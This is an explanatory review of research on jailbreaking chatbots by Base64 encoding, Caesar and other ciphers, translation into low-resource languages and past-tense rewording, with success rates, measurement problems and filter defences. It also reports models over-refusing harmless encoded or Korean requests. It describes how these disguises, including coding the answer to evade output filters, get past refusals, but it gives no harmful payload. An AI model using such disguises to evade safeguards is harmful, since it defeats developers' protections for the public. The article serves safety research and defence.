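# Jailbreaks by encoding, cipher, translation and past tense

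## How refusals can fail to cover what a model understands

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks are long role plays, and others are strings of gibberish found by computer search. In 2023 and 2024, researchers described a simpler kind. They took a request that a chatbot refused and changed only its form, by encoding it, writing it in cipher, translating it into a language with little text online, or putting it in the past tense. The leading chatbots of the time often answered the altered request.

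In the past tense, the harmless question "How do I bake bread?" becomes "How did people bake bread?" In Zulu, the word for bread is "isinkwa". A Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, turns "bread" into "euhdg" if the shift is three. Base64, a standard way to write computer data using 64 printable characters, turns it into "YnJlYWQ=". A model that can read all of these forms still understands most of what is asked, so it is odd that it should stop refusing a harmful request written in one of them. The usual explanation is based on how developers make a chatbot and how much text they use at each stage.

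### What refusal training covers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The web contains some Zulu, some Base64 and some pages about ciphers, so a large model learns a little of each.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until developers instruction-tune it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on replies that people wrote to user prompts, then on people's preferences between answers, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the criteria.

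Refusal training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a short apology, and trains the model to produce the apology. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, built two datasets of this kind for experiments on open models. The small one had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the large one had 5,000 and 30,000. Even the large one is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Safety training can also come last, as in the procedure described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), where the company first trains a model for helpfulness with no safety data.

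No training set can include every wording of every harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusals therefore have to generalize from a few examples per harmful behaviour to all the phrasings the developer left out. They often do, and models refuse many paraphrases that never appeared in their training.

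### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sets up the kind of test that most of this work uses. An attacker takes a request P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′. The attacker can type into the chat window but cannot see the model's weights or edit its hidden instructions. Wei and colleagues labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer to P, or unclear, as when the model could not follow the input or described a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. They did not grade the answers for accuracy.

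Later studies mostly use a program or another model to label answers. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it as a function that takes the answer and the original request and returns yes or no, and the attacker tries to find any prompt that gets a yes. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels at least one answer a jailbreak.

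When a request counts as a success if at least one attempt works, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an extreme example in which an attack that works on one try in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 160 requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers vary widely. The attack success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% on the same model with one try per request, though it used a different judge. Comparing one method's rate over twenty attempts with another's over one attempt therefore doesn't show which method works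 better.

Judges also make errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The models still score 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore reflect little real difference in their success rates.

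A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on many different harmful requests without anyone adapting it to each, so it takes little work to reuse. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method that searches for a string of characters to attach to a request, takes more. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, the search ran for 500 steps on every prompt, and the method needs access to some model's weights to compute gradients. Translation needs neither the search nor the weights. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) puts the price of Google's translation service at $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request costs a fifth of a cent, and Base64 encoding is free. Past-tense rewording takes somewhat more work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 versions of each request, but they gave it the same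 instruction every time.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later papers still lean on both.

Competing objectives occur when a model's training to follow instructions or continue text conflicts with its training to refuse. Suppose a user asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The request looks harmless, and instruction tuning favours obeying it. After that phrase, a refusal would be unlikely given the text in pretraining, so the model tends to answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the phrase with "Hello!" On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4's rate of on-topic answers fell from 22% to 6%, as this explanation predicts.

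Mismatched generalization is a failure in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its refusals do not. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may have learned from the web to follow requests in Base64, while its safety data contained no refusals of such requests. It can then comply without any conflict between its goals, because nothing in its training connects Base64 with refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

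Wei and colleagues classified encoding attacks as mismatched generalization. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, did the same for ciphers, Yong and colleagues for translation, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion for the past tense. Translation and the past tense are clearer examples than ciphers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion deliberately left out any instruction about how the reply should begin, although they expected one to raise their success rate, because they wanted to show a gap in generalization. In the cipher experiments, Yuan and colleagues told the model to act as a cipher expert and showed it sample exchanges with unsafe replies. Both techniques exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions and continue a pattern, so competing objectives probably explain some of the success.

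The categories also lack sharp boundaries. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third, lack of robustness, for harmful content that the safety data covers, but too thinly. A past-tense question in plain English could plausibly belong in this category, since its language and topic are familiar and only the phrasing is unusual.

### Three factors behind a harmful answer

Neither explanation deals with the most ordinary reason for a rewording to fail, which is that the model cannot read it. A simple formula brings this in:

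S = u × (1 − r) × q

Here S is the chance of a harmful and useful answer, u is the chance that the model understands the input, r is the chance that it refuses an input that it understands, and q is the quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula crudely treats understanding as all or nothing, though a model may understand a request's topic and miss its purpose. Quality matters too, as Yong and colleagues noticed that answers obtained through translation were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak.

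The figures in this table are invented, with q set to 1.

| Invented model | Understands the input (u) | Refuses what it understands (r) | Harmful and useful answers (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Stronger | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Strongest | 99% | 98% | 2.0% |

The weak model refuses almost nothing and is fairly safe only because it can hardly read the request. The stronger model understands 19 times as much, and although it also refuses more, S rises roughly tenfold. The strongest model understands barely more than the stronger one, but the share of understood requests that get past refusal drops from 50% to 2%, and S drops with it. So the weakness can grow with ability and later shrink. Real models also show the rise in u. Yuan and colleagues got sensible replies to a Caesar cipher from GPT-3.5 in none of the cases they checked, and from GPT-4 in 94%.

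The refusal factor is hard to measure because a model can refuse text that it does not understand. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral-7B, an open model, refused every request they wrote in the mathematical bold alphabet, harmful or harmless, and could not decode any of them. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests in that alphabet.

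To test whether a model's refusals depend on the content of a disguised request, Zhang and colleagues also send harmless requests on the same topics in the same disguise. They subtract the refusal rate on the harmless requests from the rate on the harmful ones and call the difference the harm gap. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the researchers swapped letters for look-alike characters (homoglyphs), inside a prompt announcing an encoding, it refused 99% of both, and the gap was zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in that disguise but only 30% of the harmless ones. The two models refused the disguised harmful requests at similar rates, but only Qwen's refusals still depended much on what the request was.

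### Whether scale closes the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not, on their own, fix either failure. They attributed the failure from competing objectives to what training optimizes. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method GPT-4 builds on, to give preferred answers, but also to stay close to the pretrained model and to predict pretraining text. The last two goals can conflict with safety in models of any size. Wei and colleagues suggested that incorporating human values from pretraining onward might solve this. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports encouraging results for a related idea, safety training before the usual fine-tuning. Attack success rates stayed low even after later fine-tuning without safety prompts.

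On mismatched generalization, *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that models gain abilities with scale, and each new ability lets them understand another form of input that refusals have to cover. For instance, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, but GPT-4 could, with fewer safeguards than in plain English. Abilities also combine, so the number of forms can grow very fast.

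"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" therefore proposes safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards must understand every form of input that the model understands. A small filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may also need help with obfuscated text. The proposal is persuasive as a minimum, but parity of understanding is clearly not enough. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and still answered some of them, so a high u in the formula does not guarantee a high r.

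What the argument establishes is the absence of a guarantee. Wang and colleagues express the same idea with an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that train on one kind of data and face another:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two + λ

The distance is measured between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of input, and λ is a remainder that training cannot remove. More refusal examples can reduce the training error while leaving the distance large. Because this is an upper limit, a large distance means only that refusals may fail on the new inputs, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

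Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using their small and large refusal sets. With the larger set, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 66% to 50% on the 8B model and from 69% to 40% on the 70B model. The larger set hardly helped against SelfCipher, a prompt from Yuan and colleagues that tells the model the conversation is in code. Its success rate rose from 50% to 58% on the 8B model and fell only from 96.5% to 94.5% on the 70B model, which was much more vulnerable to it. These SelfCipher results are shaky evidence about real ciphers, because the prompt keeps every word in ordinary language.

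In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues drew 64 answers per request instead of one and scored the best of them. The success rate of past-tense requests on the smaller model fell from 50% to 20%, so the model could answer many of these requests safely but didn't do so consistently. They then trained the same base models to reason about a request's safety before replying. With the large training set, SelfCipher stopped working on both model sizes (0%), and past-tense requests succeeded 17% and 19% of the time. The harmful requests in the training data were the same as before, so the improvement came from how the models learned to respond to them.

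OpenAI took a similar approach with its o1 model, training it to learn the text of the company's safety policies and reason about them. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had used ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, as their example of a code that GPT-4 could not reliably follow but a successor might. In a sample published by OpenAI, o1 decodes a ROT13 request, recognizes the trick and refuses. This is a single case that the company picked, although OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios.

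Ordinary fine-tuning, without this kind of reasoning, gives a less clear-cut result. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model, through the published stages of its post-training. Its harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 under homoglyphs. Training therefore increased the gap by about as much for disguised requests as for plain ones, and the difference between the two conditions barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34.

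## Base64 and ciphers

Encodings and ciphers change every letter of a request but keep its meaning, so they directly test whether refusals depend on meaning or on familiar wording. An encoding is a public format that anyone can reverse. Base64 splits every three bytes (24 bits) of data into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The word "hello" is five bytes long and becomes "aGVsbG8=", where the equals sign pads the last group of four characters. Wei and colleagues mistakenly describe Base64 as using three characters for each byte, which would make "hello" 15 characters long, but this error does not affect their results.

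People use ciphers to keep messages secret, so the reader needs a key as well as the method. In a Caesar cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet, so a key of three turns "hello" into "khoor". In a jailbreak, however, the attacker wants the model to read the message.

A model can learn to read Base64 and ciphers from the web. Programming tutorials print Base64 strings beside the text they stand for, and pages about the Caesar cipher usually include worked examples, so a model that learns the mapping gets better at predicting such pages. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) tested this ability in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, using 501 harmless texts in each of nine schemes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of the Caesar texts and 96% of the Morse code texts without error. It decoded none of the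 texts in Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed group of five As and Bs.

Bacon's cipher is about as simple as Morse code but much rarer online, so the result fits the idea that models learn codes from examples in their training text. But Bacon's cipher also makes a text five times as long, which could cause errors by itself.

### The Base64 tests of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on 32 harmful requests, half of them from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's. In the main version, they encoded the request and asked for the answer in Base64. They then tried each step separately and ran a similar test with ROT13. The table gives the share of requests with each outcome.

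| Model and disguise | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, only the request in Base64 | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| GPT-4, only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |

Without any disguise, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Base64 made a large difference to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 but none to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not follow the encoded text. The sample is small. With Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 requests and Claude v1.3 answered 12, and a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's rate runs from about 20% to 52%.

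Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. Their results hardly support this, since the difference is three requests against two on GPT-4 and none against one on Claude v1.3. The results more strongly support the finding that encoding both works far better than encoding either alone. Their explanation is that a model's tendency to refuse depends partly on the words it has already written. A refusal usually opens with a stock apology in plain language, and safety training presumably contained few or no apologies in Base64. If so, refusal training has a gap for unusual outputs as well as unusual inputs.

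GPT-4 gave no clear response to 20 of the 32 ROT13 requests. It answered five of the other 12 and refused seven, so the attack's success rate on those 12 was 42%, no lower than for Base64. The overall success rate was low because GPT-4 read ROT13 poorly, not because it refused more reliably than it did with Base64.

Wei and colleagues also combined Base64 with tricks that exploit instruction following, and these attacks against GPT-4 succeeded on 56% to 94% of the requests.

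Base64 alone soon stopped working. Later in 2023, Yong and colleagues tried it on the June version of GPT-4 with the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. It succeeded once (0.19%), and GPT-4 refused 99.62% of the requests. Plain English succeeded slightly more often, at 0.96%. Yong and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against the attack.

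The change of requests could explain the drop, but a popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests and still worked on 56% of AdvBench in the later study. Since a jailbreak can work on AdvBench, a targeted fix seems the likelier explanation. It is less clear what GPT-4 learned from the fix, because Yong and colleagues sent no harmless Base64 requests for comparison.

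### CipherChat

Any fix OpenAI made for Base64 did not carry over to other codes. In August 2023 Yuan and colleagues published CipherChat, a method for holding a whole conversation in cipher, and tested it on the same June version of GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 199 requests from each of 11 domains of a Chinese safety benchmark, such as crime, insults and privacy, and ran them in Chinese and English. Each prompt gave the model the role of cipher expert, an explanation of the cipher and three unsafe sample exchanges. A program deciphered the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe. In the crime domain, human reviewers found its judgments correct 96.3% of the time.

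The English ciphers included Morse code, a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, and ASCII, a standard numbering of characters in which "hello" is 104 101 108 108 111. Yuan and colleagues ran the same test with SelfCipher, which is presented as a code but leaves every word in ordinary language.

The next table covers English requests about crime. An answer is valid if it is natural and relevant to the request. Refusals evidently count as valid, because plain requests produced 100% valid answers and no unsafe ones.

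| Form of the conversation | GPT-3.5 Turbo, valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with unsafe examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

Across all 11 domains, ASCII produced unsafe answers 72.1% of the time with GPT-4 and 23.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was "too smart to be safe" because its greater ability to follow ciphers made it more dangerous.

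Some of the evidence fits this well. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no valid answers in Morse code or Caesar, and neither did the open models Llama 2 and Falcon in Caesar. Yuan and colleagues also made up ciphers with random alphabets that could not have been in any model's training data. These failed even with more than ten examples, so the attack depended on codes that GPT-4 already knew. The ASCII results also fit. Dividing unsafe answers by valid ones gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. These are rough estimates, as the valid rates rest on 50 answers each, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo understood requests less often and was no safer when it did understand them.

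Anthropic's Claude 2 fits the slogan poorly. It gave valid answers in ASCII 96% of the time, and none were unsafe, so a model that can read a code evidently won't always answer harmful requests written in it. Falcon-Chat, with 180 billion parameters, fits poorly for the opposite reason. It could not follow ASCII or Caesar at all, yet 70% of its answers under SelfCipher were unsafe, almost the same as GPT-4's rate. SelfCipher contains no actual cipher, so a model can fail that test without being smart enough to read one.

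### How much of the effect comes from the cipher

SelfCipher makes it possible to estimate what the cipher itself contributed. Yuan and colleagues repeated the crime test on GPT-4 with parts of the prompt removed or replaced. These are the resulting shares of unsafe answers:

| Prompt | Morse code | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher (plain text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
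| No text about being a cipher expert | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| No example exchanges | no valid answers | no valid answers | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Harmless examples in place of unsafe ones | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Within a row, the difference between a cipher and SelfCipher is roughly what the cipher added. With the full prompt, it added nothing or almost nothing, so telling GPT-4 that the conversation was in code worked as well as using a code. Without that statement in the prompt, a real cipher raised the rate by 52 to 60 percentage points. Either could therefore replace the other, provided that GPT-4 also had unsafe answers to imitate.

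Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher brings out a "secret cipher" inside the model. They cite a few replies in which GPT-4 wrote cipher-like strings, and a test in which the unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0% when the prompt named English instead of a cipher. That test shows that mentioning a cipher matters. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a hidden cipher, is that a conversation supposedly in code looks unlike anything in refusal training, and GPT-4 then copied the examples.

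The row with harmless examples is the best test of a pure gap in refusals, because the prompt contains no unsafe answers to copy. In that row, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 40% of the requests in Morse code, 26% in Caesar and 2% in ASCII. The cipher alone therefore accounts for perhaps a third to two thirds of the Morse code and Caesar results, and for very little of the ASCII result. Most of the unsafe answers in ASCII depended on the unsafe examples, which fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization. These proportions are for one domain and one version of GPT-4, and would probably change with another model.

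### Filters that cannot read the code

Many developers supplement a model's refusals with a filter, a separate and often smaller model that checks requests or answers. A filter that cannot decode a request can either let it through, even if it is harmful, or block all such requests, including harmless ones.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested filters around GPT-4o and reported both outcomes. The task was to decipher texts, not act on them, and the score is the share deciphered without an error. The figures below are for the Caesar cipher.

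| Filter | Harmless texts deciphered | Harmful requests deciphered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 76% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% |
| Unusual-text filter on the input | 10% | 6% |
| Llama Guard on the finished output | 91% | 7% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had little effect when it checked the enciphered input. The second filter, which flags statistically unlikely text, stopped nearly all Caesar texts regardless of content. It did not detect codes reliably, however, because it let Morse code through, and 90% of harmless texts and 86% of harmful requests in Morse were deciphered.

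Llama Guard flagged the harmful sentences when it checked the output instead of the input, because GPT-4o had by then turned them back into plain English. Maskey and colleagues count this as over-refusal, arguing that deciphering a harmful sentence is not the same as carrying it out. That is a fair complaint about this task. A more serious limitation for jailbreaks is that the attacker can also ask for the answer in code, as Wei and colleagues did with Base64, which makes the output as unreadable to the filter as the input.

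An ordinary program can decode well-known formats such as Base64 before the filter checks the text, with very little computation. It can also try all 25 shifts of a Caesar cipher. But there are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, ways to rearrange the alphabet, too many for developers to prepare for each one. A filter for codes in general must either match the main model's ability to interpret text, as safety-capability parity requires, or detect that someone is setting up a code.

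Anthropic has tried the second approach. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one filter for inputs and another for outputs. They trained the input filter to block attempts to establish coded communication, as well as requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. The filter can therefore stop a coded exchange without decoding it. In tests about chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These figures cover many kinds of jailbreak, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blocking codes.

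A year later, Anthropic's researchers described a remaining weakness in that system's output filter. An answer that uses agreed code words can look innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Base64 is less of a problem because it can be decoded without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate filters with one that checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system and 13 in 695,000 to the old one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but with only two cases the difference could easily be chance.

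Disguise also worsens the answers an attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions through two attacks that disguise both request and answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. In the earlier formula, these attacks lower both the chance of refusal, r, and the quality of the answer, q. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the loss varied so much between the two attacks that someone could probably find a third with a smaller loss.

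### Codes and newer models

By 2025, simple disguises of the input had become one of the weaker ways to attack a leading model. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 tests with 13 techniques on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They grouped the techniques by the defence each was meant to bypass and gave partial credit for answers that leaked some harmful information. Techniques aimed at checks on the literal text of a request, which encodings also try to evade, scored 13%. Those aimed at checks on the output scored 72% to 79%. Partial credit makes these scores higher than ordinary success rates. Across the whole study, the weighted score was 52.7% and the plain success rate was 22.6%. The gap between the groups is still large, but the 13% covers a whole family of disguises, and a model that does well against the family could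 still do badly against a particular cipher.

Combining techniques can still work where single techniques mostly fail. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attack success on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with several, none of them an encoding. Yuan and colleagues' finding that invented alphabets fail is out of date. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that some newer commercial models can follow unfamiliar substitution alphabets and refuse less when they do, while older models such as GPT-4 produced only gibberish.

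## Translation into low-resource languages

In a translation attack, the user sends only the request, translated into a language such as Zulu, without the role play or sample answers in the cipher prompts. Unlike a past-tense request, the translated request shares almost no words with the English examples in refusal training. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, set the cutoff at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Swahili makes up 0.0095% of it and Zulu 0.0011%.

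### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In October 2023, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand in the same three categories as Wei and colleagues, calling an on-topic answer a bypass. The last column of this table is calculated from the others and excludes unclear replies.

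| Language | Bypass | Refusal | Unclear | Bypass, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0% | 1% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |

In many of the unclear replies, GPT-4 only named the language or translated the request into English. In others it misread a word, for example mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. Hmong looks safer than Zulu only because GPT-4 so often failed to reply clearly, which means a low u in the earlier three-factor formula, not a high r. Yong and colleagues did not determine how much of the confusion came from Google's translations and how much from GPT-4. In the other eight languages, which they class as mid- or high-resource, the bypass rate ranged from 0.6% (Italian)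 to 13.3% (Bengali).

The paper's headline figure is 79%, which no single language came near. It counts a request as broken if any of the four low-resource translations got through. If successes in the four languages were independent of one another, the expected figure would be a little higher:

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 0.84

The shortfall suggests that some requests get through in several languages and others in none. Someone who tries all four languages and can recognize a good answer therefore succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 53% for someone who always uses Zulu.

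Pooled in the same way, the four mid-resource languages reach 22% and the four high-resource ones 11%. Later work often leaves out this detail. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, compares the 79% with a rate "below 15%" for high-resource languages. But the 79% is a pooled rate, while the 15% is a ceiling for individual languages. The gap between low- and high-resource languages in GPT-4 was large by either measure.

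### Whether the answers were any use

Yong and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's answers contained "actionable items" that could help a user do harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, doubted this claim. They tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". They print one case in full, a request about explosives. The original paper had shown only the start of GPT-4's answer to this request, so they ran it three times on the same version of GPT-4. All three answers opened much like the published one, then gave advice to plan, gather materials, build and test, without any usable detail.

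To measure this kind of emptiness, they had a language model score each answer with a formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how convincing and how specific the reply is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread and the model replies that one should plan the loaf, collect ingredients, assemble them and make changes if it goes wrong. A judge might give this 3 for convincing and 2 for specific, which become 0.5 and 0.25, so the score is their average, 0.375. A judge that looked only for refusals would record a complete success. If the judge finds nothing in the reply specific enough to help, it is instructed to treat the reply as a refusal, and the score is zero.

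Souly and colleagues checked the new scorer against human ratings of 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreaks, including translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for stock refusal phrases scored the answers an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did, compared with 0.01 higher for the new scorer.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models worse at answering as well as less likely to refuse. A bad answer from an ordinary chatbot may come from unwillingness or inability, so the paper used two tests in which unwillingness was not a factor. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. The second applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, performance tended to be worse with the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals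 in ordinary models.

That is a trend across 37 methods, and it doesn't measure how much ability a model loses in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Dolphin may also be worse than GPT-4 at reading those languages, which would exaggerate the loss.

The three repeat runs support the finding that GPT-4's refusals weakened in low-resource languages, since GPT-4 refused in none of them. However, they cast doubt on the claim about useful help. One request in one language is too little evidence to correct the 43% figure, let alone the 79% one, but the share of requests that yielded dangerous instructions was probably well below both.

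### Newer commercial models

Yong and colleagues used machine translation, while Deng and colleagues used human translators for MultiJail, a benchmark they published the same month. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), MultiJail contains 3,150 requests in ten languages, of which Bengali, Swahili and Javanese count as low-resource. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that Deng and colleagues found unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

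That ratio no longer holds for most leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 models and found unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Three open models account for essentially all of the difference, with gaps of 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5 (7.8 billion parameters) and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other ten had an average gap of about −0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were marginally safer in the low-resource languages.

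Lee and colleagues report some results carelessly. They write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but they list Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8. They also call the overall difference statistically insignificant (p = 0.24), but with 81,900 answers, a difference of that size would be highly significant in a simple test that treated each answer as independent. The gaps for individual models are more informative, and most are small.

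Marx and Dunaiski reached a similar conclusion from older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa, translated them back, and kept only the 47 that best survived the round trip, so bad translation is less likely to explain a failed attack. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model was still safest in English, and 47 requests are too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points. But the rates are far below GPT-4's in 2023. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports low StrongREJECT harm scores for translation alone.

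Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with multi-turn conversations, though translation does not seem to have been the reason. With machine-translated conversations, the average success rate was 73% in English, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Native speakers who corrected the prompts and continued the conversations raised the Zulu rate to 62%, which Marx and Dunaiski argue shows that translation quality was the critical factor. But people also raised the English rate to 88%, where there was no translation to correct, so much of the improvement probably came from people adapting their questions to the model's replies.

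Closed models also did better in the most recent results. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models that could call software tools. When the four closed models responded to harmful requests without calling a tool, they refused in all 234 Lao and all 192 Haitian Creole replies that a judge checked. Among the open models, Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful replies without a tool call in any of seven languages, while Gemma-4-31B gave them at rates of 1.7% to 24.5%, with the highest rate in Igbo. These figures don't cover what the models did with tools.

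A language other than English can even make a closed model more cautious. Lee and colleagues wrote short, plain harmful requests in English and in Korean, a language with far more training text than Zulu. Five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6 points more often. Some of this caution is over-refusal, since the same study found that models in some cases refused harmless requests about twice as often in Korean as in English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and also found both too much refusal and too much compliance. The safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

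### The gap in small open models

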